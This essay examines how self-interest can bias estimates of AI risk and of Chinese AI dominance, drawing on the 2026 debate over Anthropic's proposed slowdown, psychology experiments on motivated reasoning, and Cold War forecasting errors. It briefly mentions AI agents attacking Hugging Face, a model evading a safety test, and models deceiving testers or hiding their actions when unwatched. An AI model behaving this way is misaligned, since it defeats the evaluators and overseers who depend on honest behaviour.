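On 11 September 2026 news broke that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It hoped to raise $100 billion at a valuation of around $2 trillion, according to a Reuters report cited by Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The next day Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for a slowdown and for curbs on China's access to chips and to the outputs of American models, which developers can use to train cheaper copies. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him within hours.

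Global Times questioned Amodei's motives on three grounds. The first was timing. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, suggested that Anthropic could present any weakness in its revenue growth as "responsible leadership". The second was that Anthropic had promised more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud business over ten years and about $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX, commitments that are mostly useful to a company that expects to keep growing. Third, Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that established companies could afford the additional tests and audits under the rules, while smaller ones would struggle.

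Sacks, who had by then left the White House, made a similar accusation from the opposite political direction. He called the proposal regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes rules to protect itself from competitors. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article in his favour, traces this charge back to May 2025, when Sacks said that losing control of superintelligence was a legitimate worry but that Anthropic had inflated it far beyond the evidence. In August 2026 he compared pre-release tests to a queue at an American driving licence office, and predicted that China would win while companies waited.

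His alternative is to discipline developers through product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products do, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He told the companies to slow down if they thought it necessary and to stop asking for anything in return. "If you can't control it, then don't do it," he said in an interview quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. Liability could work well for a faulty medical program, but it is a much weaker deterrent against a disaster that would bankrupt the company or leave nobody to sue it.

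Amodei has also given these reasons for years. In 2023 he told Congress that AI would pose "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two or three years, but argued that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. His January 2026 essay, as summarised in Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, called for chip controls, safety research and transparency rules. In June he argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were moving far too slowly for the technology. He had wanted to restrict China for years, so the plan to sell shares cannot explain why he wanted to.

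In September he made a new request, that the whole industry slow down. A share sale was approaching, but OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face that summer, and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned with a warning about the race. The timing fits both a financial motive and concern about safety.

It is also unclear whether a slowdown would make Anthropic richer. Asianet Newsable points out that slower development could save billions in training costs but could also let rivals catch up. In October, Bonifacic (2026, *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*) found signs in the share sale paperwork that Anthropic was worried about its regulatory future. Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* argues that the company's concern about AI risk is both sincere and good for business, because it helps Anthropic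 recruit researchers who share it.

The effect on competitors depends on the kind of rule. Requiring expensive audits is hardest on small companies, as Liu Dian said. A limit on model capability restrains the leader first and gives everyone else time to catch up, unless the leader can also keep competitors from getting chips and models. Amodei's package combines a slowdown with curbs on China, so it would protect American developers from Chinese competition while they slowed down, but it would do less to protect Anthropic from OpenAI.

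Amodei would have reason to ask for that combination if he were sincere, but he might ask for much the same thing if he cared only about the share price. The sincere reason comes from the simplified race model, in which a leader with a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay in front, so it can slow down only if its rivals do too or have fallen further back. The same reasoning is a reply to Sacks's demand that worried companies simply stop, since a company that stopped alone might hand the lead to a less careful one.

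### Interests on the other side

Sacks's accusation deserves the same scrutiny. If he still holds his stake in xAI, he has a financial interest in one of Anthropic's competitors. But Musk, who owns xAI, supported the slowdown, which suggests that he did not expect it to ruin the company.

The Chinese government would gain from weaker American controls, and Chinese companies have a large business to protect. Global Times boasts that Chinese models account for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, more than the American share. Curbs on using American models' outputs would hurt some Chinese developers. The newspaper relied on analysts at Chinese institutions, and it quoted Sacks on regulatory capture without mentioning his opposition to a pause that might help China. Even so, its point that large companies can bear compliance costs more easily than small ones is standard economics.

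Groups that warn about catastrophic AI depend on grants and attention, both of which might shrink if the danger seemed small. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a foundation that works on global catastrophic risks. It is the main funder of the publication Transformer and also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. Hashim, one of Liu's three co-authors, edits Transformer. Transformer discloses the funding, but its criticism of the race story still comes from people whose funder wants to reduce catastrophic risk from AI.

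The same foundation has supported people who helped make the case for controls on China. It funded RAND, which published models of a race by Abraham and colleagues and by Root, and a Georgetown research centre whose former staff shaped Biden's chip policy. The foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million, and its own former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. This makes it hard to treat "safety money" as an interest in one policy. A donor who fears misalignment might want a secure American lead or a treaty with China, depending on which seems more likely to prevent it.

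The next table shows which way each group's interest would push two of the estimates if it had any effect. These are inferences from what each group stands to gain, and they do not show that anyone has distorted a number.

| Group | Possible gain | Chance of Chinese dominance (r) | Chance of misalignment (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military suppliers and the Pentagon | Contracts and budgets | Higher | Lower |
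| Developers that oppose safety rules | Lower costs, quicker releases | Higher | Lower |
| Developers that want safety rules and chip controls | Protection from competitors | Higher | Higher |
| Chip companies that sell to China | Sales | Lower | Lower |
| Safety groups | Grants and influence | Unclear | Higher |
| The Chinese government | Chips, and markets for Chinese models | Lower | Unclear |

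Large companies push estimates of m in both directions. The pressure on r is more one-sided within the United States, where chip companies are the main group that would profit from a low estimate. A politician in Washington will therefore hear many well-funded arguments that China is about to dominate AI and fewer that it is not. This would be true even if every speaker were honest, because organisations choose speakers whose honest opinions suit them.

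However, the number of groups does not measure their strength. The $100 billion that Anthropic hoped to raise is more than 3,000 times the foundation's old grant to OpenAI. But a researcher at a small charity that would close without its next grant may have as strong a personal motive as an executive.

### Two objections

A claim can be true even if the person making it stands to gain from it. OpenAI stood to gain from saying that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to overtake the United States by 2030, but China's own plan of 2017 gives that year as the target for becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation. Anyone can check the plan, so OpenAI's motive hardly matters. The motive mattered more in 2017, when Altman warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of public dollars so that OpenAI could compete, because his listeners could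 not find the evidence elsewhere. One official later concluded, according to a New Yorker report that Liu cites, that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

Most of the probabilities in the case for AI hegemony are closer to the second example. Nobody can look up the chance that a two-year American lead would prevent a catastrophe, so listeners have to rely on the judgement of whoever gives the number. How far they should trust that judgement depends partly on whether whoever gives it stands to gain from the answer.

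A second objection is that the interested parties often know the most. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* observes that knowledge of advanced models' strengths and weaknesses is found mainly inside the companies that build them. A government that ignored everyone with a stake in AI would ignore most of the people who have seen the newest models at work. When Anthropic reports that a model evaded a safety test, few outsiders have better information.

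But this expertise covers only part of the calculation. An engineer who has watched a model try to deceive its testers has learned something about m, but nothing about whether the Politburo would use superintelligence to dominate other countries or whether a losing power would bomb a data centre. Intelligence agencies know more about those questions, but they have budgets to defend. The objection is therefore much stronger for claims about what models can do than for the claims about China that companies make in the same documents.

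### Evaluators and auditors

Commitments made in September 2026 could let outsiders learn some of what the companies know. Anthropic promised to place outside evaluators inside the company, and Altman said that OpenAI would take similar steps. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that includes an external auditor (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

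An evaluator tests a model, for instance by checking whether it hides what it is doing when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching. An auditor checks whether a company has followed its own procedures. A company could pass an honest audit with procedures that are too weak for its models, so the evaluator's work matters more for m.

That work is less independent if the company chooses the evaluators, pays them and can end their access, because they then have a reason to avoid embarrassing it. Bond issuers paid the agencies that gave high ratings to mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, and the agencies' reputations did not prevent serious mistakes. Money from safety donors would remove that pressure but might create pressure to find danger. One remedy would be to give two teams with opposing sympathies the same access and let both publish without the company's permission.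 If both teams found a model dangerous, Sacks could no longer dismiss the finding as Anthropic's marketing, and Amodei would have a harder time arguing for a slowdown if both found it safe.

Even ideal evaluators would leave much of the argument to people with a stake in it. Evaluators could report how a model behaves today, but someone would still have to estimate how its successors will behave when several companies are competing to release them. Evaluators inside an American laboratory would also learn nothing about r, the estimate on which American interests are most one-sided. A comparable check on r would need people who can read the intelligence on China's AI programme, have no stake in contracts or chip sales, and are free to tell the public when a warning overstates the evidence. Neither of the September commitments provides for such people.

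## How interest distorts judgments of risk

Knowing what people stand to gain from an estimate does not show whether the gain has changed it. A defence contractor who tells Congress that China will probably dominate AI may be exaggerating on purpose. Or he may have talked himself into the claim, or gone into the business because he already believed it. Interest can be linked to an estimate in four main ways, and different evidence would point to each.

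| Route | What happens | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate exaggeration | The contractor thinks the chance of Chinese dominance is 5 per cent and tells Congress it is 30 | Private memos, bets or investments that fit the lower figure |
| Motivated reasoning | He wants the threat to be large, weighs the evidence accordingly and comes to believe 30 per cent | Private and public figures that agree, and that rose after he acquired his stake |
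| Selection | He already believed 30 per cent and founded his company for that reason | An estimate that was just as high before he had any stake |
| Selective publication | He commissions ten studies and releases the three most alarming | A list of every study begun, compared with those released |

### Honest estimates that mislead as a group

Selection can create a large difference between groups' average estimates without anyone changing their mind. Suppose half of 100 researchers put the chance of catastrophic misalignment at 5 per cent and the other half at 20 per cent. If 40 of the more worried researchers and 10 of the less worried ones take jobs at safety organisations, the average estimate there is 17 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for all 100. A senator who consults only safety organisations will hear an estimate above the field's average, even though every witness is sincere.

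Medicine offers the clearest evidence of selective publication, because American drug companies must report trials to the Food and Drug Administration even if they never publish them. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared the agency's files on 74 trials with the medical journals. Journals had published 37 of the 38 trials that the agency considered positive. They never published 22 of the other 36, and they published 11 in a form that made the drug look effective. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that nearly all the trials had succeeded, when only about half had. A think tank that studies the Chinese threat has no similar duty to report its unpublished work.

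*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review of medical evidence by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, draws on 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27 per cent more likely to report that the product worked, and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. But they did no worse on standard checks of method, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. A sponsor can get a good result from a well-run trial by testing its drug against a weak competitor, for instance. Similarly, someone who commissions a war game about AI can run it well but choose a scenario in which the country that falls behind always loses. The 27 per cent figure can't be applied to such forecasts, though, because it comes from trials that measured real patients.

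### Predictions from an assigned side

Comparing contractors with professors cannot isolate the effect of an interest, because people's beliefs can influence which career they choose. Experimenters solve this problem by assigning the interest at random.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of participants 27 pages of testimony from a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. Participants predicted what a judge would award, with a small bonus for accuracy, and then tried to negotiate a settlement. Some learned whether they were the plaintiff or the defendant before reading the testimony, and others only after making their predictions.

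Among pairs who knew their roles from the start, plaintiffs predicted awards about $18,600 higher than defendants did, a large gap for a case in which the judge awarded $30,560. Among pairs who made their predictions before learning their roles, the gap was about $6,900, which could only be chance. Knowing the roles early also raised the share of pairs who failed to settle from 6 to 28 per cent. The design is based on the idea, explained by Autor (2006) in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, that it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate afterwards. If this is right, an analyst who studies China's AI programme before joining a defence company should be less biased than one who first studies it on the job.

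The result has held up only in part. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and again found that early knowledge of roles made settlements less frequent. But the effect was much smaller, and their statistical analysis mostly favoured there being no effect. They still consider the replication successful because most of their results were in the same direction as the original ones.

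*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann 2020) provides stronger evidence that a role distorts predictions. Spamann randomly assigned 391 law students to roles in a mock Supreme Court argument of a real insider-trading case. Half of the students who argued for the government then predicted that it would win, compared with a fifth of those who argued against it and 40 per cent of those who played justices. Most of the students had held their roles for 40 minutes or less. Reminding some of them to answer as "a neutral, sober observer" had no detectable effect.

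Spamann's method is useful for unique events because it does not require knowing the right answer. If two randomly chosen groups read the same material and give different probabilities, at least one group must be wrong. The method cannot identify which one, and a difference does not mean that everyone was biased. Spamann points out that a 30-point difference would be consistent with 70 per cent of the students having no bias.

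The students apparently had no reason to lie, since the survey was anonymous. Other experiments tested sincerity more directly. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, participants linked to an interested party gave biased judgments in public and then similar ones in private, when they had a clear incentive to be objective. In *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014), participants drafted arguments for one side of a criminal case, and an offer of €100 for correctly predicting the court's ruling did not remove their bias. If the participants in these experiments had been exaggerating deliberately, they would have stopped once they had more to gain from honesty, so they seem to have believed what they said.

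### How people convince themselves

The psychologist Ziva Kunda described how wanting a particular conclusion can bias people's reasoning in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). In her account, people try to build a case that would persuade an impartial observer, and they give up the conclusion if they can't. But their wish for it influences which memories they search, which rules of inference they apply and how hard they look for flaws. They don't notice this influence, so they feel objective. In one of Kunda's own studies, women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced than other women by an article linking caffeine to a breast disease. Men, whom the disease did not threaten, showed no such difference.

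People can also protect a convenient belief by avoiding information that might contradict it. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang tested this in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007) by letting participants divide money with a stranger. When participants could see both payoffs, 74 per cent chose $5 each over $6 for themselves and $1 for the stranger. In another version, participants saw only their own payoffs and could click a button to learn the stranger's at no cost, but 44 per cent did not click. When the hidden payoffs were the same as in the first version, only 38 per cent chose the equal division. These groups were small, but Linh Vu and colleagues pooled 22 studies in *Ignorance by Choice* (2023) and found that about 40 per cent of participants avoided such information.

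An AI company that has too much to lose from delaying a release has a similar reason not to commission a test that might reveal a hidden goal in its model. Without the test, its executives could truthfully say they know of no such goal. The comparison is loose because the participants had only a few dollars at stake and nobody would later hold them responsible for what they had failed to find out.

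Interest can also affect which comparisons people choose. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Both sides compared local salaries with those in "comparable" districts, but the unions tended to pick better-paid districts than the boards did. Autor notes that the unions' lists may have been bargaining tactics instead of sincere beliefs, and that a field study cannot rule out other causes. Forecasters are similarly free to compare AI with nuclear weapons or with electricity.

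Bias can persist even when a person has no financial stake. Spamann reports that students in experiments like Engel and Glockner's stayed biased after they had given up their roles and had nothing left to gain. He suspects that people who work on one side of a case fit the evidence into a coherent story and then keep believing it. An engineer who leaves an AI company and sells her shares might therefore keep the company's view of the risk for years.

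In *Hawkish Biases* (2009), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon describe a bias that does not depend on financial interest. They reviewed the errors psychologists had found in human judgment and concluded that most make hawks more persuasive than the evidence warrants. People tend to explain a rival's hostile acts by its character and their own by circumstances. An American official may thus see China's $47 billion chip fund as proof of ambition and American export controls as a necessary defence. Leaders are also too optimistic about winning and undervalue concessions an adversary offers.

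The psychologist Lee Ross gives an example of the last error in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995). Interviewers asked Americans about a plan for deep cuts in nuclear weapons. When the interviewers attributed it to Ronald Reagan, 90 per cent thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States, compared with 44 per cent when they attributed it to Mikhail Gorbachev. Some of this discount is reasonable, because a rival rarely proposes something against its own interests. China Daily's suspicion of Amodei's slowdown is partly reasonable for the same reason.

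Kahneman and Renshon extrapolate from individuals in laboratories to governments, and they do not claim that hawks are always wrong. Optimism can also mislead advocates of restraint, for instance about how reliably inspectors would find a secret data centre. Kahneman and Renshon's argument is best taken as a reason to check estimates of w and r even when the person making them has nothing to gain.

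### Why deep uncertainty leaves more room

Kunda argues that evidence limits how far people can believe what they want to believe. An insurer who wants to believe that young men drive safely will soon see accident records that show otherwise. But published estimates of the probability of catastrophic misalignment range from a small fraction of one per cent to well over half, and intelligent people defend figures at both ends, so a forecaster can adopt almost any of them without feeling dishonest.

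Interest has more room to distort an estimate that has several parts. An impartial analyst who puts each step of the earlier four-step chain at 50 per cent gets 6.25 per cent for the whole chain. An analyst at a company that wants fewer rules puts each step at 40 per cent, and one at a charity that needs donations puts each at 60. Nobody would call either figure unreasonable for any single step, but the results are 2.6 and 13 per cent, a fivefold difference.

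Reading more may not bring opposing estimates of risk closer together. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) reports experiments on wage bargaining in which extra background information made judgments more self-serving, and negotiators' recall was biased too. A 300-page assessment of China's AI programme gives both hawks and doves more facts to select in support of their views.

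An analyst who overstates the chance of losing control of AI by 2100 will probably never get feedback that exposes the error, and people learn slowly even from feedback they do get. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, cite a study of civil trials in California in which 61 per cent of plaintiffs and 24 per cent of defendants had rejected an offer better than the result they got in court. These cases had all failed to settle, so the most realistic litigants were probably missing. Lawyers with more years of experience did no better. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, suspect that a lawyer would need many disappointing verdicts before blaming her own judgment instead of the judges.

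The experiments therefore give good reason to expect that working for one side of the debate over AI hegemony will shift people's sincere estimates of events like these, but almost no basis for saying by how much. The participants were mostly students with a few dollars or a grade at stake, and it is unclear whether a billion dollars would make the bias larger or make people more careful.

### How much to discount an interested source

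Even when a source's bias has not been measured, a simple calculation shows how an official should treat a source with an interest. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a threat is high. A neutral source says "high" in 80 per cent of cases where the threat is high and 20 per cent of cases where it is low. A source that profits from alarm says "high" in 95 per cent of cases where the threat is high and 80 per cent of cases where it is low. The official can work out how much each report should change her estimate by imagining 100 such threats, of which 20 are high and 80 are low.

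| | Neutral source | Interested source |
|---|---|---|
| Says "high" when the threat is high | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Says "high" when the threat is low | 16 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Chance of a high threat after "high" | 16 in 32, or 50% | 19 in 83, or 23% |
| Chance of a high threat after "low" | 4 in 68, or 6% | 1 in 17, or 6% |

The interested source's warning raises her estimate by only three points, from 20 to 23 per cent, but its reassurance lowers the estimate by 14 points, as much as reassurance from the neutral source. Testimony against a source's own interest deserves nearly full weight. If a chip company that wants to export to China warned that Chinese dominance was close, or a missile maker said it was not, officials should pay attention.

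Before correcting a developer's risk estimate for self-interest, readers have to be sure whether that interest favors overstating or understating the risk, since a developer that calls its own product dangerous may want rules that hold back its competitors.

Discounting a self-interested warning should move the official's estimate back towards her starting estimate of 20 per cent, but never below it. Even a warning from a source that always says "high" should only leave her estimate unchanged. Someone who hears a self-interested warning about China and concludes that China must be harmless has overcorrected. A failure to offer evidence can sometimes be informative, though. If a contractor has had years of access to intelligence and every incentive to find proof, but offers only a slogan, the official may reasonably suspect that he found none.

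Repeated warnings add less evidence than they seem to. Five interested sources who reached the same conclusion independently would raise the estimate to 37 per cent, and it would take about eight to match one neutral source. If all eight had read the same report, their agreement might count for little more than one warning. Many well-funded sources in Washington warn about China, and an official who treated them as neutral and independent would soon be almost certain of a threat, even though the evidence puts its probability below 50 per cent.

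The calculation also depends on knowing whether the source is neutral or interested. If the official thinks a stranger is equally likely to be either, hearing "high" raises her estimate to 30 per cent. It also raises the chance that the stranger is interested from 50 to 72 per cent, because interested sources say "high" much more often.

### Measuring bias among AI workers

The rates of 95 and 80 per cent are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain for people who work in AI. Researchers cannot assign jobs at Anthropic or Palantir by lottery, but they could ask the same people for their estimates before they apply, after a year in the job and after they leave. Selection would appear as a difference already present in the first estimates, and motivated reasoning as a later change.

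However, a new employee gains information as well as an interest. Someone whose estimate of misalignment risk doubles after six months may have become loyal to a company that emphasises danger, or may have watched an unreleased model deceive its testers. It would be better to compare colleagues who see the same models but hold different amounts of stock, ideally because of chance differences in when they were hired or how the share price moved. This would still isolate the effect of interest less well than Spamann's experiment, since the most committed employees may join earliest.

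Researchers would also need to state in advance which direction they expected, because otherwise a critic could treat either result as evidence of bias. If employees with more shares gave lower estimates of misalignment, the critic could say that they wanted to release products quickly, or, if their estimates were higher, that they wanted to make the company seem important.

Private behaviour is a partial check on deliberate exaggeration. Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, for example, suggests that he believed his own forecast of spending on AI. It is harder to find a bet that reveals how likely someone really thinks a catastrophe is, because nobody could collect the winnings if it happened.

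### Disclosure and other remedies

People usually try to remedy a conflict of interest by disclosing it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested whether this works in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants saw a jar of coins briefly and from a distance, then estimated its value with help from an adviser who had examined it closely. Advisers who were paid more when participants' estimates were accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who were paid more when the estimates were high suggested about $20 if this was kept secret and about $24 if they had to disclose it.

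The people receiving the advice discounted it more after a disclosure, but not by enough, and their average estimate still rose from about $17 to $18. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect a discount, or because they feel free to do so once the other person has had fair warning. The official in the earlier calculation would face the same problem if disclosure led her interested source to say "high" in 95 per cent of low cases as well as high ones. That answer would then be worthless, and even a three-point increase would be too much.

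Unlike an adviser in a laboratory experiment, who never meets the other participant again, a well-known executive has a reputation to protect and rivals who will check his claims. Disclosure can also change which interests people accept. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Those who knew they would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to refuse it, and their advice improved. This suggests that government advisers on AI should have to disclose their shares early enough to sell them before they start work.

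Neither selling shares nor hearing a lecture on bias will help someone who already believes a one-sided story. Babcock and colleagues report that disputants who learned about self-serving bias expected it in their opponents but thought themselves immune. In their 1997 experiment, they asked some of their 98 business students to list the weaknesses of their own case before predicting the award. Making the list reduced the gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' predictions from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35 to 4 per cent.

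Listing the weaknesses in one's own case takes little effort, and an agency that warns of Chinese dominance could easily include its best reasons for thinking the danger smaller. The exercise may work less well for people with real stakes. Stark and Milyavsky cite a study of practising lawyers in which the same kind of prompt did not work, perhaps because the lawyers were more invested in their cases than students are. In their own experiment with 468 law students, listing weaknesses reduced the bias in predictions of the judge's award but not in judgments of what would be fair. An American planner who listed weaknesses might therefore revise his probability of Chinese dominance and still assume that American hegemony would do no harm.

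## Earlier estimates of danger used to argue for supremacy

Governments and their advisers have made some estimates of foreign dangers that supported arguments for American military supremacy. Historians can now compare several of these estimates with what happened.

### The atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1950

The United States was the only country with atomic weapons until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Some people wanted the United States to use the bomb, or threaten to, while the monopoly lasted. They expected the two countries to fight sooner or later, and thought the war would be far more destructive once both sides had atomic weapons.

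Although the philosopher Bertrand Russell had gone to prison for campaigning against the First World War, in the late 1940s he wanted a world government with overwhelming force. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, quotes a December 1947 speech in which Russell proposed that an alliance invite the Soviet Union to join and go to war if it refused. In June 1948 Russell wrote that even if peace lasted for a time, one had to expect that "sooner or later war would break out".

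Scholars disagree about what to call this policy. Perkins calls it a conditional form of preventive war. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, thinks the threat was meant to prevent a war, because Moscow could avoid an attack by accepting international control of atomic energy. The distinction matters less if nobody expects Moscow to accept. In 1947 Russell thought it "highly probable" that the Soviet government would give way. In March 1948 he offered no opinion, and in a private letter that May he said he did not think the Russians would yield without war. He still endorsed the threat in that letter, but in public he was by then mainly urging the West to strengthen its defences.

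Russell thus kept supporting the threat after he lost confidence that it would work, probably because his support depended more on how he ranked the outcomes. Blitz describes a 1948 article in which Russell listed six possible futures. He ranked a stable division of the world first, although he thought it unlikely, and an early war ending in American victory second. He left two futures unranked because he considered them highly improbable, and one of these was Russia returning to capitalism. Over the next half-century, the world was stably divided and then Russia returned to capitalism.

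After the Second World War, the mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, urged the United States to build more powerful atomic weapons and use them before the Soviet Union had its own, according to *Passing of a Great Mind*, his obituary in Life magazine (Blair, 1957). In 1950, after the American nuclear monopoly had ended, he was still telling people who talked of bombing the Russians tomorrow, "why not today?"

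Material interest explains little of these overconfident forecasts of war. Russell had no money or office to gain, though a Western victory would have served his cause, world government. Von Neumann was the Air Force's principal adviser on nuclear weapons, but Blair presents von Neumann's view as a cold deduction from his beliefs that world government was inevitable and that it could never come while Soviet communism dominated half the globe.

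The argument combined the forecast of a later war with a forecast that an early war would be short. Russell told an audience in November 1948 that such a war would end "fairly swiftly". In May 1949 a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that the existing plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities would kill as many as 2.7 million people and would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

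The historian Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war became widespread in those years, though leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans disliked the thought of striking first. Time's *Background For War* (1950) gave the main argument in favour, that American atomic superiority would never be greater. In April 1950 the government rejected a surprise attack in a policy paper known as NSC 68. The paper, which Blitz quotes, says that responsibility for such an attack would be "morally corrosive". It also says it is doubtful that a military victory would bring the United States much closer to winning the contest of ideas.

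### What the long peace says about the forecast

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The political scientist Graham Allison, in *The National Insecurity of AI*, thinks that someone in 1945 or 1950 could have got odds of 1,000 to 1 against seven decades without nuclear war. How much this record weakens the pessimists' forecast of nuclear war depends on how soon they expected it.

Suppose an observer in 1945 is 99 per cent sure of a theory that gives a 90 per cent chance of nuclear war in any 20 years. She gives the remaining 1 per cent to a theory that puts the risk at 0.5 per cent a year. The chance of 80 years without nuclear war is one in 10,000 under the first theory and 67 per cent under the second. After 80 such years, her confidence in the first theory should have fallen to about 1.5 per cent.

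Russell's "sooner or later" is much harder to refute, because an annual risk low enough to fit 80 years of peace can still make war very likely over several centuries. Luck may also explain much of that peace. According to Allison, President Kennedy put the risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If Kennedy was right, the peace since then is weaker evidence that the danger was always small. Warnings like Russell's may even have helped prevent the war they predicted, by encouraging governments to install hotlines and negotiate treaties.

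Russell's advice looks worse than his forecast. A nuclear war next year would prove him right that one was coming, but following his advice might have led to a war in 1948 and the loss of eight decades in which billions of people lived without nuclear war. However, a war with today's arsenals could kill far more people than one in 1948. There was also an alternative to both an early war and a late one. In 1947, the diplomat George Kennan had proposed that the West patiently contain Soviet expansion, without threats that would make it humiliating for Moscow to back down. Blitz criticises Russell for apparently never engaging with this argument.

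### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile, and within weeks it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Late that year, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the Air Force projected that the Soviet Union would have 500 such missiles by 1960, and the CIA projected 100. The Soviets had deployed two by the end of 1960.

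*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), an internal CIA history, compares later projections with the launchers that analysts eventually counted. The agencies' joint estimate of February 1960 was mainly the work of a CIA analyst, and the Air Force added a dissent.

| Date | Launchers later counted | Joint estimate | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
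| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The Air Force stood to gain from high estimates of the Soviet threat, because it flew the American bombers and was building long-range missiles. Its intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, argued that the Soviet Union wanted decisive superiority, not just the ability to deter an attack. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, preferred the low end of the range in the joint estimate.

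Self-interest fits this pattern well but accounts for only a small part of the error. For mid-1961, the Air Force's figure was within the joint range. The US State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* adds that every agency thought it unlikely there would be more than 200 missiles by then. Even the low figure of 140 was 35 times too high. The Air Force's estimates stand out only in the later years. For mid-1963, its figure was wrong by a factor of seven, and the joint estimate by a factor of four or five.

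The American agencies all wrongly assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy the SS-6 missile in large numbers, because Soviet engineers kept testing it. They based the low end of their range on the output of one factory and the high end on the output of two. They did not know that Soviet leaders had decided to deploy very few. When the estimate came out in February 1960, nobody had identified a launch site.

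Some evidence correctly suggested that the estimates were too high. A panel of experts had expected 20 to 30 Soviet tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but there had been only 15 by August. The panel concluded that Moscow was not running a crash programme. The CIA adopted this view and lowered its figures, though not nearly far enough.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, added to the exaggeration by boasting in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing missiles. A CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. He later told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. A rival may also have an interest in exaggerating the danger, which an analyst who discounts only the claims of hawks at home may miss.

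John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed missile gap in 1960 and expanded the American missile force as president. The United States had at least as many of these missiles as the Soviet Union throughout the period of the supposed gap. Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the story that the outgoing administration had withheld the facts from Kennedy. The Arms Control Association says it is hard to tell whether the Air Force or the candidates who used its figures were insincere, and it criticizes Kennedy more for how he used the numbers than for the numbers themselves.

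Satellites settled the dispute. Howard Stoertz, who worked on the estimates, says in an interview from the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1986) that nobody could tell how big the programme was without looking at a lot of territory, which became possible only in 1961. That September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

### Team B, 1976

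After the missile gap, American forecasters made the opposite mistake and repeatedly underestimated the Soviet missile build-up of the 1960s, as the strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in 1974. His criticism helped persuade George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, to let outside experts write a rival assessment of the same secret evidence in 1976.

The best-known panel, usually called Team B, studied Soviet aims. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led it, and its members were hawks who distrusted détente with Moscow. Several of them, including Pipes and the former official Paul Nitze, also belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger, which began campaigning that autumn for more military spending. Their interest was therefore more political than financial.

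Team B concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and believed it could fight and win a nuclear war. It expected the Soviets to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had about 235. When it found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, it suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one that Americans had failed to notice, and by that reasoning a lack of evidence could never lower the estimate of the threat.

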